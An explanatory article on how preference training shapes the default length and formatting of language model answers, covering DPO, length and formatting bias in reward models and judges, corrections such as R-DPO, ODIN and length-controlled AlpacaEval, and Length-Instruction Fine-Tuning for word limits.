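# User control over the length, style and format of language model output, and its relation to default helpfulness

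## The difference between a default and a control

A large language model generates text in response to a prompt. It can present the same facts in a sentence, a bulleted list or several pages, and in a formal or chatty tone. A developer can train the model to use a good form by default, give the user control over the form, or do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, uses the request "Give me information about Coco Gauff" (a tennis player) as an example of a prompt that leaves the length of the answer open. A few sentences, a few paragraphs or a document of many pages could all be suitable. The right length depends on context that the prompt omits, such as the application in which the answer will appear and whether the user is listening to it or reading it on a phone or laptop. The user will get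 an answer of some length without specifying one, but adding "The answer should be 300 words or less" removes most of the doubt about what length is wanted.

### Default, control and default helpfulness

A *default* is what a model does when the user gives no instruction about the form of the answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes defaults as "best guess" behaviour that users and developers can override. A *control* is any way for a user or developer to set a property of the output at inference time (when the trained model is in use). *Default helpfulness* is how highly judges rate the model's answers when nobody has asked for any particular property.

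The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) justifies writing defaults down on the ground that deriving the right form from general principles each time is impractical and makes behaviour harder to predict. Its example is a request for code, where the model must decide whether to explain the code or just deliver something that runs. For length, the document lists considerations on both sides. Thorough answers inform the user, and a complete email is more useful than half of one, but padding wastes the reader's time and the developer's money, since developers generally pay by the token. These considerations do not determine a specific word count. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026 because it held that form should adapt to each user. The model then has to guess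 more of the form itself.

The line between a default and a control is not always clear. Someone who opens a conversation with "yooooooooo" has given no instruction about tone, yet the 2025 document called for a casual greeting in return, and OpenAI counts such cues as an implicit override. Under the definitions above, the casual greeting is still a default, because the user has set nothing and the model has only guessed better from the prompt.

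A little notation helps here. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program picks one, and the process repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for the answer, the default is therefore a distribution over answers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_i$ is the *i*-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Let *c* be a requested property, such as "at most 300 words". The controlled model is then

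$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, c, y_{<i}).$$

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines controlled generation by the same step of adding a condition. It requires the text to satisfy that condition and to remain fluent, helpful and varied. In its example of text that meets only the first requirement, a request for gardening advice gets the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which is on topic but ungrammatical. Any test of a control therefore has to measure whether the text satisfies the condition separately from the text's quality.

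Researchers use *steerability* to mean how closely a model follows users' instructions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with the older aim of training one behaviour acceptable to everybody. No single behaviour would be acceptable to everybody in the Coco Gauff example.

### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is an instruction in the prompt. The user types a word limit, which reaches the model as more text. Nothing enforces the limit, so the model follows it only as well as it has been trained to. The wording can also be vague. *DIAL* (2026), a paper from universities in Singapore and MIT, gives the example of a user who writes "Keep it short", gets a much shorter reply than they wanted, and has to rephrase and try again. The paper argues that prompting gives no reliable, fine-grained control over how strongly an instruction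 applies.

A parameter is a value that an application sends alongside the text. One example in the 2025 *Model Spec* is `max_tokens`, an integer that caps how many tokens the model can generate. The cap always holds, so it can cut an answer off in the middle of a word. OpenAI therefore wanted the model to be told the cap. If a user asks for a rewritten code file that will not fit under a cap of 1,024 tokens, the model should deliver the first part, explain the limit and offer to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a comparable control in ChatGPT, a slider that lets paying users on the Plus and Pro plans choose how much effort goes into a response.

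Saved settings spare users from repeating their preferences. *New ChatGPT Personality Settings Allow Users to Adjust Warmth, Enthusiasm, Emoji Use* (Ratnam, 2025) describes a menu where users can set ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, and frequency of lists and emoji to "more", "less" or "default". Users who don't change these settings stay on the default.

Decoding rules act on the step at which the program picks the next token. One of them, classifier-free guidance, uses both of the distributions above. In *DIAL*'s formulation, the program computes the next-token probabilities once without the instruction and once with it, and then combines them:

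$$p_\alpha(y_i) \propto p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})^{\,1-\alpha}\; p(y_i \mid x, c, y_{<i})^{\,\alpha}$$

At α = 1 the model behaves as if the user had typed the instruction. Smaller values move it back towards the default, and larger ones exaggerate the instruction's effect. Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, one that ends the answer and one that continues it. The default gives the ending a probability of 10%, and "Keep it short" raises that to 40%. Setting α to 0.5 gives about 21%, and setting it to 2 gives 80%, so α controls how strongly the model favours a short answer. The drawbacks are that every token requires two passes through the model and, as *DIAL* finds, the text loses coherence beyond α = 2.

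### How developers train and measure a default

Developers commonly shape *p*(*y*|*x*) with *preference pairs*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A model that has already learned from good example answers writes two answers to the same prompt *x*. A human labeller then marks the better one as the winner $y_w$ and the other as the loser $y_l$.

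To learn from many such pairs, the procedure assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and when the gap is wide, the higher-scoring answer is nearly certain to be preferred. A *reward model* is a second network that learns to estimate these scores from the pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately.

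The ideal outcome of all this has a known form. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues' insight was to run that relation backwards. If the scores determine the ideal model, then a model's own probabilities imply a set of scores, and no separate reward model is necessary. Their method, DPO, reads the score of an answer off the language model itself:

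$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \,\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then trains the model directly on the pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, θ stands for its weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs. The fraction is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, the fraction is initially 1 for both winner and loser, and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the winner becomes ten times likelier while the loser becomes ten times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.489. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight in each update. The penalty for drifting from the reference model remains, but as *A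 Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it now works implicitly, through the denominator.

An ordinary preference pair contains a prompt and two answers, but no *c*, so it teaches the model about *p*(*y*|*x*). Whatever form the labellers preferred therefore becomes part of the default. If they preferred longer answers, the default answers become longer too (the *length bias*).

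AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with fixed baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo. A language model picks the better answer to each prompt, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The tested model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means that it matches the baseline. Only three of the 805 prompts state a length, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, so the win rate is close to a pure measure of default helpfulness. But the prompt gives the judge no more information than it gave the model about how much the user wanted to read. To test a control, a researcher must also count how often the answers fail to follow the request.

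### What a control is worth: an illustration

The following numbers are invented. Of the users who send a certain prompt, 60% want a short answer and 40% want a long one, and each answer has this value to each group:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want short (60%) | 10 | 5 |
| Users who want long (40%) | 4 | 10 |

A model that always answers briefly averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. One that always answers at length averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.0, so the short default is better. If every user had a control that worked perfectly and took no effort, the average would be 10.

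Most people may never use a control, though. If a random 30% of users set it and the other 70% keep the default, the average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7.6 = 8.32. The control then adds 0.72 to the average, out of a possible 2.4.

The assumption that the 30% are random matters, because people who are happy with short answers have little reason to look for a setting. If the 30% all came from the group that wants long answers, the average would rise to 9.4. So a control that few people use can still provide most of its possible benefit if those who use it are the people the default serves badly. For that to happen, those people need to know the control exists.

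Preference training can turn a 60/40 split among the same users into a nearly uniform default. If each user acts as a labeller and votes for the answer they prefer, the short answer wins 60% of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to give either answer, the formula for the ideal model makes the short answer about 58 times as likely as the long one, so the trained model gives it roughly 98% of the time.

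Votes also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If a short answer were worth 1 instead of 4 to people who want a long one, always giving long answers would be the better default, scoring 7.0 against 6.4 for always giving short ones. But every vote would stay the same, so the trained model would too.

### One set of weights for both

A model follows typed instructions only if it has learned to, which usually takes more training. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trains one model on both ordinary preference pairs and pairs whose prompts include a word limit. The same weights θ then produce both the default answers, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the answers under a limit $c$, $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, so training on prompts with a limit can also change the default answers.

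The joint training does shift answers to prompts with no added limit. A version of Meta's Llama 3 8B averaged 188 words on these prompts after ordinary DPO and 158 after the joint training, while the average for Llama 2 70B Chat rose from 218 words to 242. Some of this may be noise between training runs, but because the two models moved in opposite directions, it is hard to predict how joint training will change a default. OpenAI's 2026 account of the Model Spec reports, more generally, that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

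One way to avoid the problem is to leave the model's weights unchanged. *DIAL* freezes the language model and trains only a small add-on that imitates guidance in a single pass, so switching the add-on off restores the original default exactly. When the weights do change, the two goals may conflict. Engineers then describe the trade-off with a *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which neither goal can improve without making the other worse.

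With the invented numbers, if a random 30% of users set the control, the average benefit across all users is 0.72 points. Any damage to the default affects the other 70%, and a drop of about 1.03 points in the value of their answers would cancel that benefit. If only 10% of users set the control, a drop of 0.27 points would be enough.

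## How training for helpfulness set the default length and format

Length bias is the most studied example of how preference training shapes a default, and it can arise without anyone deciding that answers should be long. People who compare two answers pick the longer one slightly more often, so the reward model learns to score long answers highly, and reinforcement learning then lengthens the answers.

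From 2023, researchers tried to remove the extra length, mostly by looking for a better single default. Each correction relies on an assumption about how long an answer should be.

### From a small preference to a long answer

The preference for longer answers in the data is usually modest. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured it in two public datasets of human judgements. In conversations collected by Anthropic, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet after ordinary DPO on these pairs, a 2.8-billion-parameter model produced answers about twice as long as those in the data.

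Language models that act as judges also tend to favor longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared the lengths of winning and losing answers in two large collections of judgments. Where people had voted, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Where GPT-4 had judged, the averages were 325 and 239. The gap is much wider for GPT-4, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the collections contain different answers.

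The calculation that turned a 60% majority into a 98% default also partly explains why a small preference for length leads to long answers. With the same β and reference model, even a 55.7% preference for the longer of two answers makes it about ten times as likely as the shorter. A smaller β should allow more lengthening, and Park and colleagues did get longer answers when they lowered it. The model can also generate answers longer than any the labellers compared, and the learned scores for those answers are extrapolations.

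Reward models can rely on length even when labellers care about it only a little. To find out why, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked how reward models ranked each training pair over several rounds of training. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together, which means that the models had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the models ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in pairs they ranked confidently but wrongly. Length is easy to detect, and a small set of easy pairs seems to have had a disproportionate effect on the scores.

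### Reinforcement learning with nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from length. They used versions of Meta's Llama 7B and three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions with pairs of answers ranked by upvotes, and they used 100,000 of these pairs. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of assistant replies generated by a language model, with one reply in each pair deliberately worse. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it to train the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm).

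| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The third row comes from sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after PPO within each bin. If PPO had improved the answers themselves, scores would have risen within the bins, but on WebGPT they hardly did. That comparison rests on little data, because few WebGPT answers after PPO were as short as the ones before it. Still, a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model gave only 15% on the same measure.

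The experiment in the last row replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close its length came to a target, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. PPO against this formula produced almost the same win rates over the starting model as PPO against a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

The results don't quite fit the idea that the judge, a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, was just counting words. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained with the learned reward, and still nearly matched it. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Training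 for length may therefore have improved the answers somewhat, though a learned reward ought to do better than a word count.

One group of researchers tried to stop PPO from lengthening answers. They strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, subtracted points for length, rescaled the rewards and left long answers out of the updates. These changes generally slowed the growth, but answers still ended up longer than before PPO, and some runs failed to train. The researchers also balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where answers fell to 148 tokens and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

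### Corrections and the length they assume

The bluntest correction is a price per token. Training maximises *r*(*x*, *y*) − α|*y*| instead of *r*(*x*, *y*), where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer and the developer sets α. Park and colleagues worked out the equivalent for DPO, which has no separate reward model to subtract from. They solved for the ideal model under the new objective and ran the relation backwards, as in the original derivation. The score of an answer becomes $s_\theta(x,y) + \alpha|y|$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the comparison. The new loss, usually called R-DPO, is

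$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

The length term reduces the influence of pairs with a longer winner by making their loss smaller, since a pair with a smaller loss changes the model less. The term accounts for part of the labeller's choice in advance, so the model has to learn only the rest. With α at 0.01, a value that Park and colleagues used for the conversations, a pair whose winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser starts training with a weight of 0.38 in the update, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. A pair whose winner is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62, about 1.65 times the weight of the pair with the longer winner.

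The fairest test of R-DPO compared models whose answers had the same average length, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models trained with R-DPO's length term won more often than models kept short by a high β, by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. R-DPO penalizes every extra token equally, whether it lengthens a one-line reply or an essay. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO computes the likelihood of an answer, and reports answers 10–40% shorter along with better performance.

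*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, corrects the reward model itself. It gives the network two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, and trains their sum to predict the labellers' choices. A second loss pulls the two apart:

$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score doesn't correlate with it at all. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues plotted win scores against answer length for many training runs and compared the Pareto fronts. The two-part model gave a better front than an ordinary reward model, even one with heavily tuned penalties and clipping. But it assumes that good answers aren't longer, on average,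 than bad ones, which is a stricter assumption than a per-token penalty makes. If careful answers do tend to be longer, the quality score must leave out some of what makes them good.

Correcting for length doesn't always require retraining the reward model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the scores that the reward model gives to answers of similar length, and subtract it. Suppose, for illustration, that answers of around 300 words score 2.0 on average and answers of around 100 words score 1.2. A 300-word answer scores 2.3 and a 100-word answer scores 1.8. The estimated bonus is 0.8 larger for the long answer, so after the correction the short answer scores 0.3 higher. In practice they fit a smooth local regression instead of taking plain averages.

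The method improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that true quality is the same, on average, at every length. It changes a reward model with little length bias only slightly, but it can't distinguish a bias towards length from a real advantage of longer answers.

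A later paper, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), fits the length bias more closely. It trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then retrains the reward model so that its scores don't correlate with those predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. The fitted reward rose steadily with length for short answers and more slowly for medium ones, but varied erratically for long ones. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too small for some lengths and too large for others.

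On human preference data, Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 80.1% of the time when labellers had chosen the longer answer and 58.7% when they had chosen the shorter. After the correction, the figures were 71.2% and 67.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. They argue that this fall is partly an artefact, because labellers had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, which favours a model biased towards longer answers.

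Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create training pairs that ordinary preference data lack. When a reward model ranks a long answer A above a short answer B, they rewrite A at B's length, keeping its meaning, and score it again. If most such rewrites score below B, the original ranking depended on length, and they add the shortened A to the retraining data, paired with B as the winner. Other pairs hold length fixed and damage the content, to train the reward model to detect the difference. The method counts adding filler and restating a sentence as edits that preserve content. It therefore assumes that readers gain nothing from restatement, which may be false for somebody new to a subject.

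### Taking length out of the score

A developer who shortens a model's answers will probably see its benchmark results fall if the judges like length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect for GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's own baseline model. Telling the model to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information lowered its win rate against its usual answers from 50% to 22.9%. A one-sentence instruction to give as much detail as possible raised it from 50% to 64.3%.

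Their remedy is a regression on the judge's verdicts. For a model *m*, a baseline *b* and a prompt *x*, it estimates the chance that *m* wins as

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a_m - a_b + \lambda_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{\text{sd}}\right) + (k_m - k_b)\,d_x\right).$$

The difference $a_m - a_b$ measures how much stronger one model is than the other in general. The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, and the tanh function flattens the effect, so that an already much longer answer gains almost nothing from more words. The regression fits $\lambda_m$ separately for every model. The last term allows for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline. In that term, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the *k* values set how much that difficulty affects each model.

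To get the length-controlled win rate, the method removes the length term and averages the resulting probabilities over all 805 prompts. For example, if the general and prompt terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.5, the model's probability of winning that comparison is 52% with the length term and 40% without it. The length-controlled rate estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

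However, the method does not involve rewriting answers to test this. If the longer answers contain facts that a shorter version would have to omit, the regression can attribute the value of those facts to length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that equal length is a simplifying assumption. The baseline's length serves as a reference point for the comparison, but the method does not show that this length suits the reader.

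The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. The baseline model's range under the concise and detailed prompts shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, so an instruction about length can still change the corrected score. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, while leaving the best ones whole, also lifted its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% under a simple version of the correction. Limiting the size of $\lambda_m$ reduced that to 12.2%.

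After the correction for length, proprietary models with shorter answers rose on the leaderboard, and an older GPT-4 gained 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained on preferences. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the paper's test (*p* = 0.07) did not rule out chance. Arena voters also prefer longer answers, so the closer agreement suggests only that the correction removed the part of GPT-4's preference for length that exceeded theirs.

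Arena has its own correction. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, announced style control in August of that year. Arena already used the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into ratings, and style control adds the differences between the two answers as extra terms:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(z_{A,k} - z_{B,k})\Big)$$

The θ values are the models' ratings, and the *z* values describe the style of the two answers. In the first version, the *z* values covered the number of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. Each has a single coefficient $\gamma_k$ for all models, whereas AlpacaEval has a separate length effect for each model. Arena reported that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later introduced a similar control for sentiment, after newer models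 had begun to sound more emotional. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing public ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

Style predicts votes, but not strongly. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u fitted a regression to 98,000 Arena comparisons using eleven features of length, formatting and tone, and none of meaning. It reached an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Some of that may come from better answers also being longer or better organised. Style control removes the reward for extra length without adding one for brevity, so a developer who cares about the ranking has no reason to shorten a long-winded model's answers.

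### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting enters the default in the same way as length. Zhang and colleagues took answers containing a feature such as bold text and made copies with only that feature removed, producing 200 pairs per feature. A judge indifferent to formatting should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with links 87.3%, with emoji 86.8% and with lists 75.8%. In the voting data, people also tended to prefer bold text and lists, though less strongly, and showed no preference for links or emoji. A model trained on GPT-4's verdicts could therefore learn formatting habits that its users never rewarded.

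A reward model can learn to prefer lists and bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started from a preference dataset without either and added pairs in which the formatted version won. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, it chose them 77.5% of the time, and the same proportion of bold pairs raised the rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. That proportion is at most about 500 pairs, since the dataset had 71,600 before they removed the formatted ones. Even 0.14%, about 100 pairs, raised the rate for lists to 71.5%.

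The reward model behind the 57.5% figure slightly favoured bold text even though its preference data contained none, perhaps because of what it had learned in earlier training. DPO with its scores made a Llama 3 model use more bold text and lists, though the model already used both heavily. So deleting formatted examples from the preference data doesn't stop a model from formatting heavily.

Training methods that repeatedly generate new answers make format bias worse. Ordinary DPO uses pairs of answers fixed in advance. In the online version, the model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model ranks the answers, and the model trains on those rankings before answering the next batch. If bold text scores well, the model uses more of it in each round. In this experiment, one round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much format bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more.

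Like ODIN, the remedy trains one output to predict quality and another to correlate with the number of bold words or list items, then discards the second. Because bold text is rare and the correlation is meaningless in a batch without any, Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs that contained it. The corrected reward model chose bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53%, down from 89% and 92.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. But they had first removed the test pairs in which only one answer used bold text or a list, so the test couldn't detect harm when the reader needed a list.

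Correcting one bias can also leave another in place or strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several known biases, which did not include formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The way labels are collected also seems to affect formatting bias. Preferred and rejected responses differed less in formatting in a dataset where GPT-4 had scored helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately than in datasets of overall preferences.

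### When the longer answer is better

Extra length is sometimes useful, though the work described so far treats it as a mistake. A longer answer can contain more information, and a labeller may prefer it because they want to know more. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", which they expect to need a longer answer, with a question about what gives garlic its spice, which has a short one. They argue that the earlier corrections suppress length equally in both cases and therefore lose accuracy.

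Their own reward model, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two scores but doesn't discard the one for length. A third component reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, one trained on length-balanced data and ODIN, using the WebGPT comparisons:

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Error rate, length-neutral pairs | Error rate, length-sensitive pairs |
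|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two older corrections fixed many errors on the neutral pairs but introduced about as many on the sensitive pairs. After reinforcement learning, the ALBM model's answers were shorter on average than the uncorrected model's, but GPT-4o rated them better in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%. The model trained on balanced data won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%.

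These results support the objection less than they appear to. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs into neutral and sensitive by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by examining what each question required. A pair could therefore end up in the sensitive group because a labeller was swayed by length. Overall accuracy has the same weakness, since it measures agreement with labels that may be biased. Zhao and colleagues make this argument about their own small loss, and it would apply equally to the losses of ODIN and balanced data. Huang and colleagues' gain of 3.11 points came from a different benchmark, so it doesn't resolve the question either.

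Better evidence comes from a dataset of questions and rated answers from online forums on subjects such as cooking, academia and legal advice. Human ratings were linked to length more strongly in some categories than in others, and ALBM's reliance on length followed that pattern more closely than ODIN's did. If people's preference for length varies with the subject, a correction that treats all prompts alike will be wrong for some of them. The raters may still overvalue length in every category, so the variation doesn't show how much length should count.

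These experiments also don't establish whether the assistants people use in 2026 are too long by default. Most of them involve open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and they compare answers with labels or with a judge's verdicts. Researchers would need to know how much each reader wanted from the answer, which a preference pair doesn't record. ALBM can learn that legal questions usually deserve more words than cooking questions. But its only input is the prompt, so it applies the same length preference to a lawyer and a worried tenant who type the same question.

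## Training a model to obey word limits: Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning

If the lawyer and the worried tenant each typed a word limit, the model would not have to guess how much they wanted to read. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes training models to follow such limits. It argues that the corrections for length bias all assume one best length for each prompt. Its method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), turns ordinary preference pairs into training data about word limits without new human labels.

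### A limit in every prompt

The researchers first needed a way to measure how well models obey word limits. They took the 802 AlpacaEval prompts that don't already state a length and added a sentence before each one telling the model to answer in a certain number of words "or less". They set each limit to the length of the shortest answer that three strong models of the time (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) gave to the original prompt. That answer is also the baseline the tested model has to beat.

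An answer that exceeds the limit by even one word loses automatically. If the answer fits, GPT-4 sees the prompt without the limit and picks the better of the answer and the baseline. The baseline is exactly as long as the limit allows, so an answer that fits can't win by being longer. If the judge prefers length, it can still favour answers that use most of the allowance over very short ones.

These are the results for leading models in mid-2024. Developers have since replaced all of them, so the figures are history:

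| Model | Average words, no limit | Average words, with limit | Violation rate | Win rate with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 49.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 180 | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Mistral Large | 223 | 158 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 302 | 154 | 10.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 303 | 145 | 7.0% | 22.5% |

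GPT-4 Turbo violated the word limits 49.3% of the time, but it did shorten its answers by about a third. Cai, Zhu and colleagues reused the benchmark in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025) and give the average limit as 180 words. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 187 words, so it seems to have treated the limit as a target, and many of its violations were probably small.

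The automatic loss has a large effect on the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo met the limit 50.7% of the time and won 29.2% of all comparisons, so it won about 58% of those in which it obeyed. Llama 3 70B won about 43% by the same calculation, yet it finished well ahead overall. That order makes sense if the answer has to go in a form that rejects anything over the limit, but less sense for an email, where a few extra words hardly matter.

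### Two new pairs from each old one

The researchers built the training data from 3,200 preference pairs in OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. They dropped pairs whose answers differed by fewer than ten words, then made two new pairs from every remaining pair, each with a word limit added to the prompt.

If the winner of a pair has 300 words and the loser has 120, the limit in the first new pair is 310, ten words more than the longer answer. Both answers fit, so the 300-word answer still wins. In the second new pair, the program draws a limit at random between 120 and 300, for instance 200. The 300-word answer now breaks the limit, so the 120-word answer wins. The two prompts differ only in the limit but have different winners, so a model can't get both pairs right without using the limit.

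If the original winner is the shorter answer, it remains the winner. For example, if the winner has 120 words and the loser has 300, the winner meets a limit of 310 words and any limit between the two lengths.

The paper's counts don't quite fit this rule. Of the 3,200 original pairs, 223 were too close in length, and the other 2,977 produced 5,954 new pairs, as reported. The winner was longer in 1,894 of those originals and shorter in 1,083. The rule flips a pair whenever the winner is longer, which implies 1,894 flipped pairs, but the paper reports 1,083. If the rule is right, in 32% of the new pairs, rather than 18%, the model learns to prefer the answer that people had judged worse.

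The rule also makes the shorter answer win in 68% of pairs: all 2,977 with the tighter limit and 1,083 of those with the looser one. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning to be brief whenever there is a limit, whatever the number. Only the 1,894 pairs in which the longer answer wins under the looser limit count against that shortcut.

The researchers then ran DPO on the original pairs and the new ones together. Mixing the two seems important. *PositionID* (2024), which also trains models to control length, fine-tuned on length-control data first and ordinary data afterwards, and the model forgot some of its length control. A developer who trains on word limits early and then keeps training the model's default behavior on ordinary pairs could lose length control in the same way.

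### How well the trained models obey

LIFT reduced violations in all four models that the researchers trained. The table compares it with ordinary DPO on the 802 prompts with limits:

| Starting model | Violation rate, DPO | Violation rate, LIFT | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
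| Llama 3 8B | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
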